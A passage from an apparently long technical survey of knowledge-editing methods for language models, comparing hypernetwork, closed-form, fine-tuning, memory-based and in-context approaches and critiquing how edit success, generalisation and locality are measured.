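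Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, find such joint solutions by least squares. Their method, MALMEN, uses the hypernetwork's output only to determine how much each key's output should change. With the keys as columns of $U$ and the desired changes as columns of $D$, it computes

$$S = D\,U^T(UU^T + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's formula, except that it replaces the Wikipedia covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, as HORSE does. As a result, only the trained network protects other knowledge. For 512 facts in GPT-2, least squares raised edit success from 52.2% to 99.7%.

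MALMEN also trains with less memory, because it runs backpropagation through the language model and the hypernetwork separately and can split either computation into small pieces. Tan and colleagues edited 16,384 facts in GPT-J in 12.25 hours, including training, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT. They concede that the edits still don't work in reverse. For example, an edit about the capital of France doesn't help the model name the country whose capital is Paris.

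### Why a hypernetwork goes stale

MEND trains its hypernetwork with one fixed set of model weights. Edits change those weights, so after many edits the hypernetwork receives hidden states and gradients from a model that differs from the original, and its corrections may no longer suit that model. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that MEND will eventually lose all its editing ability this way. MALMEN avoids the problem only if all edits arrive in the same batch.

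RLEdit, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, introduced, trains the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits. At each step, it computes a gradient on the current model, applies the hypernetwork's weight change $\Delta_t$, and records a loss. It updates the hypernetwork only at the end of the sequence, to reduce the total

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathcal{L}_t + \mathcal{L}_t^{\text{back}} + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2 \Big).$$

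The term $\mathcal{L}_t$ covers the current edit and unrelated inputs, as in MEND. The second term applies the same loss to the previous ten facts, counting older ones less, and the third penalises large weight changes. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the hypernetwork as the agent and the negative loss as the reward. Unlike most reinforcement learning, it involves no trial and error, because the algorithm backpropagates the total loss.

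They made 8,000 zsRE edits in batches of 20. For comparison, they also retrained MEND and MALMEN on the edited model after every three batches. The cells give edit success, generalisation and locality in per cent, and the times include preparation:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.97 |
| MEND, retrained | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.8 / 8.5 / 10.2 | 5.93 |
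| MALMEN | 9.9 / 9.0 / 2.1 | 46.6 / 42.5 / 19.7 | 2.28 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 / 11.1 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 44.3 / 15.0 | 9.43 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 / 81.5 / 29.1 | 81.2 / 73.2 / 30.3 | 6.18 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 / 87.3 / 44.8 | 84.4 / 79.8 / 37.2 | 0.22 |

Retraining to fix staleness hardly helped on Llama 3, probably because a retrained MEND or MALMEN network fits the current model but is still not trained to preserve earlier edits. RLEdit's training addresses both staleness and the loss of earlier edits.

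### UltraEdit, step by step

UltraEdit removes the hypernetwork and keeps most of what surrounds it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, process a batch of facts, usually 100, as follows:

1. For each fact, one forward pass through the model gives the hidden state $h$ that enters each edited matrix, at the position where the model should produce the answer. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
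2. The method joins the two into one long vector $z = [h, g]$ and updates a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate. If it has already processed $N$ facts and the new batch has $n$ facts with mean $\bar z$, the mean becomes $\mu + \frac{n}{N+n}(\bar z - \mu)$.
3. It subtracts $\mu$ from $z$, divides by $\sigma$, and splits the result back into $\tilde h$ and $\tilde g$. The desired change in the matrix's output is then $v = -\eta\,\|\tilde h\|^2\,\tilde g$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size of one millionth.
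4. With the original hidden states as the rows of $H$ and the desired changes as the rows of $V$, it adds the following to the weights:

$$\Delta\theta = (H^TH + I)^{-1}H^TV.$$

The last formula is MALMEN's with rows and columns swapped and $\lambda$ set to 1. Since an untrained MEND network returns its normalised input unchanged, UltraEdit is nearly the same as MALMEN with an untrained hypernetwork and up-to-date normalisation. The remaining difference is that UltraEdit uses the factor $\|\tilde h\|^2$ where MALMEN would use the product of $h$ and $\tilde h$. UltraEdit's factor gives an edit success of 84.47%, against 74.27% for the product.

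Unlike ROME's value search, this procedure never checks that $v$ is enough to produce the new answer. It takes one step in a promising direction, of a size that the normalisation largely determines. The normalisation is therefore essential, as Gu and colleagues found when they made 20,000 zsRE edits to each of three models and averaged the results:

| Version of UltraEdit | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
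|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.47% | 80.19% | 41.31% |
| Normalisation in a random quarter of the edited matrices | 77.38% | 72.68% | 42.40% |
| No normalisation | 36.15% | 35.25% | 38.14% |
| Normalisation with frozen statistics | 1.11% | 1.02% | 0.07% |

Normalising with frozen statistics does far more harm than not normalising, plausibly because edits move the hidden states away from the old mean and so increase $\|\tilde h\|^2$. This makes the updates larger, which moves the hidden states even further. MEND also normalises with fixed statistics, computed on its training set, so these may be part of what becomes outdated in a hypernetwork.

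Gu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the method is stable because normalisation turns the covariance of old knowledge into roughly the identity matrix, which makes their formula equivalent to MEMIT's. This argument doesn't match the algorithm, in which the matrix $H$ contains the hidden states before normalisation. Even if $H$ were normalised, rescaling each coordinate separately wouldn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

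UltraEdit's formula leaves out the covariance, so in the earlier two-dimensional example it changes old outputs more than an equivalent edit in MEMIT's direction would. With $h = (1,1)$ and $v = (0,2)$, the formula raises the second output from 1 to 2.33, and the squared changes to old outputs add up to 2.22. A change in MEMIT's direction that reached the same output would give a total of 1.42. UltraEdit's formula also leaves out the keys of earlier batches, which ECE includes to protect previous edits.

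### Speed, memory and two million edits

Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit is over seven times faster than the previous best method and uses less than a quarter of the GPU memory. It can edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card, which they say no other method could do.

UltraEditBench, a dataset of 2,008,326 records, was built because existing datasets were too small for the number of edits to be tested. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from triples in a Wikidata-based collection. Each record has a question whose answer is to be edited, a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question. Some of the target answers are odd, such as "belgie" for a person's country of citizenship.

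The table gives results for Llama 3. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which the model labels claims as true or false. Each cell again gives edit success, generalisation and locality in per cent:

| Dataset | Before editing | After 20,000 edits | After the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 36.8 / 35.8 / 38.9 | 90.1 / 87.4 / 49.5 | 87.8 / 85.5 / 46.7 (100,000 edits) |
| FEVER | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.3 | 95.4 / 91.9 / 67.1 | 97.2 / 94.6 / 68.6 (100,000 edits) |
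| UltraEditBench | 27.3 / 26.4 / 27.2 | 85.7 / 81.3 / 68.7 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 78.1 (2 million edits) |

The method uses no training and no search, yet its edit success after two million edits was also above 80% on GPT-J, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

The locality figures, however, can't show that the edits left unrelated answers unchanged. They count correct answers to unrelated questions, and on UltraEditBench the score rose from 27% to 78%, so the edits must have changed many of these answers. The FEVER results suggest a reason, because random guessing between two labels should be right about half the time, and a model that scores 0.3% is probably not answering in the expected format. Thousands of edits would teach it the format, which would also raise its score on unrelated claims. On UltraEditBench, the unrelated questions could also overlap with facts edited elsewhere in the run.

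The main scores may also overstate edit success. In a second test on zsRE, the edited model wrote its answers freely and another language model judged them. UltraEdit's edit success on Llama 3 fell from 90.07% to 52.85%, below AlphaEdit's 58.47%. On Mistral, UltraEdit's score fell from 85.30% to 24.49%. Gu and colleagues limited this test to zsRE because of the cost of the judge, so it is unknown how the models would have scored after two million edits.

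They found almost no loss of general ability after 20,000 edits, but didn't measure it after longer runs. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that general ability declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits with both UltraEdit and RLEdit.

### Fine-tuning reconsidered

For years, editing papers included fine-tuning mainly as a weak baseline because it overfits and has side effects. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) was an early defence of fine-tuning. It computed the loss on the words of the new answer rather than on the whole prompt, and matched or beat specialised methods at editing many facts together.

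Yang and colleagues argue that most earlier comparisons used fine-tuning badly. The usual code used what they call "depth-first" training, in which the model trains on one fact until it has learned it and never returns to it. Normal fine-tuning is "breadth-first". It goes through the whole dataset several times and computes each update from a group of examples.

To test the effect of order alone, they kept the update size at one example and made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3. Breadth-first training raised edit success from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral. They also divided the 1,000 facts into five groups and followed each group through training. By the end of depth-first training, edit success was 96% for the last group but only 51% for the first, so later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With breadth-first training, every group ended at 97% or more.

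Breadth-first training didn't protect general ability. Mistral's average score on five standard benchmarks fell from 44.82% before editing to 15.64% afterwards. Computing each update from several examples prevented most of this damage. Another common baseline, FT-L, was flawed because it trained only on the last token of the answer, and its edit success stayed near zero regardless of training order.

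Yang and colleagues then looked for the best place to fine-tune. In Llama 3, they tried five choices of module in each of 32 layers. Almost all of these 160 locations gave near-perfect edit success, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed far from the layer that causal tracing identifies. Location mattered more for generalisation, which was best in early layers, and for general ability, which was best in later ones. For Llama 3, Yang and colleagues chose the feed-forward output matrix in layer 22.

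Their method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, grouped updates and a single location. They compared it with other methods on 3,000 zsRE edits and had the models write their answers freely. Each cell gives edit success, generalisation and general ability in per cent:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Seconds per edit, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – |
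| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 12.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 0.58 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 23.4 / 44.2 | 0.22 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF also scaled to 100,000 edits in Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times larger than those usually used in this field. Edit success was 99.8% and generalisation 57.6%, while general ability fell only from 64.84% to 62.54%. Restricting fine-tuning to one location matters, because fine-tuning all of Llama 3's weights cut its general ability to 40.44%.

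This comparison favours fine-tuning partly because LocFT-BF trains repeatedly on all the facts together, whereas UltraEdit and RLEdit process them in sequence. Yang and colleagues call the task lifelong editing, but their method has to fine-tune again on every fact collected so far whenever a new one arrives. If the time grows in proportion to the number of facts, adding one fact to a collection of 3,000 takes about 13 minutes on Llama 3. With facts arriving in batches of 100, building up to 3,000 would take 15.5 times as long as training on them once, or about 4 seconds per fact. That is still faster than AlphaEdit but far slower than UltraEdit.

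Yang and colleagues also replaced the locality test with general benchmarks. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can wrongly move the Louvre there too and still keep its score on school mathematics. Fine-tuning failed on locality in Meng and colleagues' test of 10,000 facts. LocFT-BF's training includes nothing to protect neighbouring facts, so its results don't show that this weakness has gone.

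### The four costs compared

| Cost | RLEdit | UltraEdit | LocFT-BF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Sample edits, and about 5 minutes of training for 2,000 edits | None beyond choosing layers | None beyond choosing a location (160 trial runs for a full search in Llama 3) |
| Time per edit, Llama 3 | 0.58 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 0.27 seconds, plus retraining when new facts arrive |
| GPU memory | Over four times UltraEdit's, if RLEdit is the "previous best" | Under 24 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model | Not reported |
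| Added cost of later queries | None | None | None |

UltraEdit, RLEdit and fine-tuning are all much faster than methods that run a separate optimisation for each fact. Even ECE's quickest variant took about 2 seconds per edit on Llama 3, assuming its batches held 100 facts. UltraEdit needs the least compute for a steady stream of edits on modest hardware. For a fixed collection of facts, fine-tuning needs about the same compute per edit and produces the new answers much more reliably. RLEdit has no clear compute advantage over either, and it needs training data that resembles the future edits.

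### What each method gives up in explanation

RLEdit's location settings differ by dataset as well as by model, and UltraEdit copies them. For Llama 3, both methods edit matrices in layers 11–15 and 18–24 on zsRE, but in layers 22–30 on FEVER. These settings worked, but they don't show where Llama 3 stores a particular fact. LocFT-BF's location also comes from trial and error. Choosing a location this way reduces edit success little, since almost any location works, but the edit provides no evidence about the model's original knowledge.

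A hypernetwork also makes the correction hard to explain. An engineer can inspect the gradient it receives and the weight change it produces, but the reason they differ lies in the weights of this second trained network.

UltraEdit's calculation is fully open. Its weight change is a sum with one term per fact,

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i (H^TH + I)^{-1} h_i\,v_i^T,$$

where $h_i$ and $v_i$ are now columns. An operator who saved these vectors could work out how much the edit about the Eiffel Tower contributed to any weight. But the terms describe the edit, not the model's knowledge. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can concentrate on punctuation or on the last token instead of the subject, so a large gradient is not a reliable sign of where the relevant information is.

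Fine-tuning mixes the facts together over many steps, so the resulting weight change is not a sum of separate contributions from each fact. The operator has to keep the full list of edits for the next round of training. This list is a readable record, and the operator can remove an edit by deleting its entry and fine-tuning the original model again on the rest.

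## Keeping edits outside the model's weights

LocFT-BF uses its list of facts only for the next round of fine-tuning, whereas memory-based methods such as SERAC consult their stored edits whenever a question comes in. They need a test of whether the question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and something that takes over if it does:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{answer from stored edit } i & \text{if } x \text{ falls within the scope of edit } i,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

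The original model $f$ never changes, so if the test correctly rejects a question about the Louvre, the answer is the same as before the edit. Locality therefore depends almost entirely on the test, as does much of generalisation.

### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

For each question, SERAC's classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller language model receives the question and that edit and writes the answer. Mitchell and colleagues train the two networks separately on sample edits, and neither depends on the original model, so the same pair can work with models of different sizes. Adding edits together or one at a time gives the same result, because each is a new entry in SERAC's memory.

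Separating the classifier from the second model makes errors easy to trace. In a hard version of zsRE, some in-scope questions require reasoning from the edit, and the out-of-scope questions closely resemble it. The classifier recognised 85.5% of the hard in-scope questions, while the second model could answer 98.7% of them, so most failures were routing errors. The second model answered at most 12.3% of out-of-scope questions correctly, so routing one to it by mistake usually produces a wrong answer.

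The classifier has particular trouble with numbers. On a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, it correctly rejected only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a fixed-length vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. For this dataset they used a slower classifier that reads the edit and the claim together.

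### GRACE: a radius around each key

GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attaches a table called a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. In GPT-type models, the key is the hidden state that enters the layer at the last token of the edit prompt. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, which GRACE finds with 100 steps of gradient descent. If $k_i$ is the key nearest to a new hidden state $h$, the layer returns

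$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \epsilon_i,\\ \text{its original output} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A two-dimensional example shows what happens when a prompt is reworded. Suppose new entries start with a radius of 1, and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" has the key $(0,0)$ and a value that produces "Rome".

1. The question "In which city would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower?" gives the hidden state $(1.4, 0)$. This is outside the radius, so the original weights take over and the model answers "Paris", as if there had been no edit.
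2. The user submits that question as a second edit. A new entry would overlap with the old one, and both have the same answer, so GRACE enlarges the old radius to 2 instead. The question now gets "Rome", but so does a question about the Louvre at $(0, 1.8)$.
3. The user then edits the Louvre's location to Berlin. The two entries overlap but have different answers, so GRACE adds a key at $(0, 1.8)$ and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, which is 0.9. The question from step 1 is outside again, and the model goes back to "Paris" even though the user had corrected that exact question.

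In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that conflicts between entries made GRACE's radii shrink exponentially over 15 edits to Llama 2. Starting radii from 1 to 500 all gave poor generalisation. After a single zsRE edit, GRACE scored 36% on rewordings, the same as the unedited model's accuracy on the dataset. They think this is because the last token's hidden state summarises a sentence's meaning poorly in GPT-type models.

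Hartvigsen and colleagues had more success with T5, an older model with an encoder that reads text in both directions. GRACE needed only 137 keys for 1,000 zsRE edits on T5. Their generalisation test was also easier, because they gave GRACE some rewordings of each question as edits and then tested it on others.

### WISE: a side copy of one matrix

WISE stores its edits in a copy $W'$ of one feed-forward output matrix $W$, and fine-tunes only the copy. To decide which matrix to use, it measures how much they disagree about the current input:

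$$\Delta(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k(x)\|.$$

Here $k(x)$ is the layer's inner activation. If $\Delta(x)$ is larger than the smallest value recorded for any edit, the layer uses $W'$. Training pushes $\Delta$ above 20 for edited prompts and below 5 for unrelated text. Without this part of the training, locality after 100 edits to Llama 2 fell from 100% to 81%. WISE also handles rewordings far better than GRACE, scoring 92% after a single edit.

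To reduce interference, WISE divides the edits into groups, applies each group to a random 20% of the copy's weights, and merges the results. It does not try to find the weights that matter for a fact. The edits still share one matrix, and the edited answers are sometimes garbled. After an edit naming Aki Kaurismäki as the architect of Lahti Town Hall, the model answered "Wime Kaurismäki".

A variant keeps several side matrices and uses the one with the largest $\Delta$. After 3,000 edits, it selected the right matrix only about 60% of the time. Training each new matrix to stay inactive on a sample of earlier edits raised the rate to 88%.

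### IKE: the edit in the prompt

IKE (in-context knowledge editing) puts the new fact into the prompt, so it also works on models whose weights the user can't access. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) place 32 worked examples before the new fact and the question. Each example pairs a different new fact with a question and its correct answer. "Copy" examples repeat the edited question, "update" examples reword it, and "retain" examples ask about something else and keep the original answer. The model has to infer from these examples whether the new fact applies to the question.

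They compared IKE with weight edits on GPT-J and CounterFact, counting an answer as correct if it was more probable than the alternative:

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 90.4% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| ROME | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |

Including the examples doubles locality compared with giving the fact alone. Zheng and colleagues also report that IKE leads ROME by 30 points in locality, but that lead is in the average gap in probability between the old and new answers. IKE is slightly behind ROME on the locality measure used in the table.

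The experiment always put the relevant edit in the prompt. With thousands of stored edits, a search step would have to find it first. The choice of supporting facts matters too. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that irrelevant, conflicting or badly ordered facts can cause errors in unrelated answers. Its method, DR-IKE, uses reinforcement learning to train a network that picks the examples.

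In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that DR-IKE rewards only edit success, which encourages the network to discard the "retain" examples. Their version also penalises failures on rewordings and neighbouring facts. On Llama 3.2 3B, it raised edit success from 87.1% to 91.1% and locality from 41.0% to 63.4%, which still left more than a third of the neighbouring answers wrong. Generalisation fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) aims for the same effect with a much shorter prompt.

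### Reading and deleting the edits, and the price

| Method | What it stores for an edit | Deleting one edit | Added work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The edit's text, about 3 KB | Delete the text | From 87 to 92 ms on question answering; from 7 to 19 ms on fact-checking |
| GRACE | A key, a value, a radius and the answer | Delete the entry | 1.32 times the original running time on T5 |
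| WISE | Nothing separate | Rebuild the side matrix without it | About 3% more time |
| IKE | The fact as text | Leave it out of the prompt | A prompt with 32 examples |

SERAC is the easiest to audit. An operator can read its list of edits and also log which one, if any, produced each answer. ROME and MEMIT don't allow this kind of logging because the edited weights act on every input.

GRACE's vectors are unreadable, but Hartvigsen and colleagues could detach the codebook and check which entry each test question activated. In their T5 run, one key served 7.3 edits on average, so deleting a key can remove several facts. Deletion also doesn't undo an entry's effect on its neighbors. In the example above, the tower's radius would stay at 0.9 after the Louvre's entry was deleted, so the tower's edit would still not apply to the lost rewording. With WISE, an operator can discard all the edits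 at once by dropping the side matrix, but can't remove just one.

Storage is a small part of the overhead at the scales tested so far. A GRACE entry in T5 takes 1,537 numbers, and most of SERAC's extra memory goes to its two networks. The store can still grow without limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a new copy of the model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the store, but that would move the edits into the weights and lose the readable list of edits.

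Routing errors are the larger problem, but even a correct match doesn't guarantee portability. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit that changes the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID would not lead GRACE to update its answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

### ALOE: an address for each weight change

ALOE, a method from September 2026, moves the scope test into the edited layer. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, start from the fact that a low-rank weight change already contains a crude test. ROME, for instance, adds its residual in proportion to how well the current key matches one fixed vector. ALOE learns that vector, which it calls an address, and adds a threshold. The layer's output becomes

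$$Wk + \sum_i u_i\, g_i(k), \qquad g_i(k) = \phi\big(\alpha_i\,(p_i \cdot \bar k - \tau_i)\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the address of edit $i$, $u_i$ is the vector that encodes the new fact, and $\bar k$ is the key scaled to length one. The function $\phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 but is exactly zero when the match is well below the threshold $\tau_i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the gate opens.

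ALOE learns the addresses from rewordings as positive examples, and from unrelated prompts and prompts about the same subject but a different relation as negative ones. The last group is meant to prevent SERAC's error, in which a question about the tower's height triggers an edit about its city. ALOE then has the model generate text and adjusts the addresses to the hidden states that occur during generation. Next, it sets each threshold so that, where possible, the gate is shut for every negative example and at least 0.9 open for every positive one. Finally, it solves for all the $u_i$ together with a least-squares formula much like MEMIT's, using gate values in place of keys, and refines them by gradient descent.

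Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, requiring exact answers. They used 839 edits from CounterFact, 1,301 from zsRE and 1,266 from KnowEdit, a collection of editing datasets. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, edit success was between 95.5% and 99.9% and locality between 98.1% and 100%, but generalisation was only 21.7% to 47.2%. AlphaEdit generalised much better on Llama 3.1, but its locality there fell to between 33% and 58%.

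The rewordings fail at the gates. In a sample of 256 CounterFact edits, the average gate value was 0.860 for the original prompts and 0.057 for rewordings, so most rewordings did not trigger the edit. GRACE has the same problem, but this method had been trained on rewordings. In a separate test, the learned addresses separated in-scope from out-of-scope prompts almost perfectly, so the later steps may make the gates too strict. Loosening the gates would be risky, because removing the threshold-setting step lowered locality by 96.5 points.

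ALOE stores a pair of vectors for each edit and needs no separate router. An operator could delete a pair, but would need a log to know which fact it carries. The remaining vectors were also fitted with that pair in place. Storage and computation grow in proportion to the number of edits.

### When retrieval does the same job

IKE resembles ordinary document retrieval. Wang, Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since retrieval supplements what a model knows while IKE overwrites a particular fact and protects the rest. The difference is small for a user who just wants the current answer. Liu and colleagues treat IKE and GRACE as forms of retrieval that also depend on search quality and add delay.

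Whether a model uses the retrieved text depends partly on the model. Mitchell and colleagues tested a version of SERAC in which the original T5 model, rather than the second model, read the retrieved edit. Its success rate was 48.7%, compared with 98.6% for standard SERAC. That T5 model had been fine-tuned to answer questions from memory. By contrast, GPT-J nearly always preferred the new answer when the fact was in its prompt, although the measure of success was more lenient.

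*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of retrieval with weight edits. They collected 506,035 question-answer pairs from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024, and applied them in eight steps to five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. For retrieval, they stored the pairs and added the two closest matches to each prompt.

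Retrieval was almost perfect on the edited questions, with nearly three times the accuracy of the editing methods, and it answered 78.6% of reworded questions correctly. ROME and MEMIT broke down within a few hundred updates, and WISE had fallen back to the unedited model's accuracy by 10,000 updates. Retrieval at most doubled the time per query. Among methods that added no query time, ordinary fine-tuning of small added matrices beat the editing methods, especially when Thede and colleagues averaged the matrices across steps.

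The near-perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the store contained the test questions with their answers. The experiment doesn't measure search over real documents, which is harder. The comparison also predates UltraEdit and LocFT-BF, which handle far more edits than ROME or MEMIT.

Retrieval did badly on questions that need two facts. To say which company makes the product that podcasts are named after, the system needs one entry linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple, but the question doesn't mention the iPod. The search found both entries for only 10% of such questions. Even when it found both, the models did little better than with the first entry alone. Accuracy on rewordings of older facts also fell as the store grew.

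Document retrieval is the better choice when someone already maintains the documents, the facts change often, and most questions name their subject. It also lets a user check the source of an answer. A weight edit makes more sense when the model has to run without a search system or when every query must stay fast.

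## Testing whether the model has adopted the new fact

The edit success rates quoted so far are based on different scores, some much easier to pass than others, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

### Four scores for one answer

Let $x$ be the edit prompt, $o$ the old answer, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the new answer $y$. CounterFact's score is a ranking. The edit passes if

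$$P(y \mid x) > P(o \mid x).$$

The zsRE score is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_t = \arg\max_w P(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\,\big].$$

This score uses teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester appends the correct answer to the prompt and runs the model once. The model therefore predicts each answer token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself.

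In free generation, the model receives only the prompt and continues from its own output. Under exact match, the output is correct only if it equals the new answer. Alternatively, a second language model judges whether the output is correct, given the question and the new answer.

Suppose each word is one token, and an edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The edited model starts its answer with "Trinity" with probability 0.5 and "University" with probability 0.4. "College" follows "Trinity" with probability 0.6. After "University", the words "of" and "Michigan" each have probability 0.9. The old answer then has probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ and the new one $0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.324$, so the edit passes the ranking test, even though the model would still write "Trinity College" if it always picked the most likely next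 word.

The table adds two other possible outputs, assuming that the new answer outranks the old one each time and that the model continues correctly once it has been given "University":

| What the model writes | Ranking | Token match, teacher forcing | Exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity College | Pass | 2 of 3 | Fail | Fail |
| University of Michigan University of Michigan … | Pass | 3 of 3 | Fail | Depends on its instructions |
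| He studied at the University of Michigan. | Pass | 2 of 3 | Fail | Pass |

The token score is the same for the old answer as for a correct full sentence, because both get only the first token wrong.

The choice of score can also change which method looks best. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* compared MEMIT with putting the new facts in GPT-J's prompt, 16 at a time. On CounterFact, MEMIT scored higher on the ranking score (86.6% to 79.4%) but lower on token match (31.2% to 39.1%). It also scored lower when the test searched the generated text for the new answer (46.2% to 51.1%).

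Searching the text for the target answer also produces errors. One model was supposed to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with "Rome". It wrote about the Italian Parliament, then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success. Such false matches became more common when outputs were longer than about 30 tokens.

### QAEdit: from 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct mistakes that models really make. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the answer is Horacio Coppola. They tried six methods on three models, one edit at a time, using only questions the unedited model had answered wrongly.

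The customary test gives the model the bare edit question, uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer, and counts matching tokens. In the realistic test, a short instruction comes before the question, the model writes until it produces a stop marker, and GPT-4o-mini judges the result. These are the success rates on QAEdit:

| Method | Llama 2, customary | Llama 2, realistic | Llama 3, customary | Llama 3, realistic |
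|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 61.1% | 100% | 56.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 91.0% | 12.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the average for Llama 2 under realistic evaluation. GRACE and WISE lower it considerably, and the other four methods average 52%. Across all three models, the average fell from 95.6% to 38.9%.

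Little of this drop comes from harder questions. The same change in testing lowered the average success rate from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Making 1,000 edits in a row reduced success much further, to about 10%.

### Where the success goes

To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues changed parts of the test one at a time, using Llama 3 and 3,000 random QAEdit questions. Arranged in sequence, their results show how the score falls as the test becomes more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

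| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of token match | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

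Adding only "Please answer the question:" and the labels "Q:" and "A:" to the prompt lowers most methods' scores by six or seven points, but GRACE's by almost 59. GRACE identifies an edit by the hidden state at the prompt's last token, and adding "A:" changes that token.

When the model generates an answer without teacher forcing, one wrong token can lead to others. The size of this effect depends on the prompt. With the bare edit question, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by less than two points and left fine-tuning's unchanged, because both models nearly always started the answer correctly.

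**Partial matches.** Token match gives credit for half of a wrong name. Replacing it with a judge lowered ROME's score by about seven points.

Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop for every method except GRACE, whose score was already near zero. The drop was even larger when the prompt was the edit question alone, with fine-tuning falling from 100% to 20.2% and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some models repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

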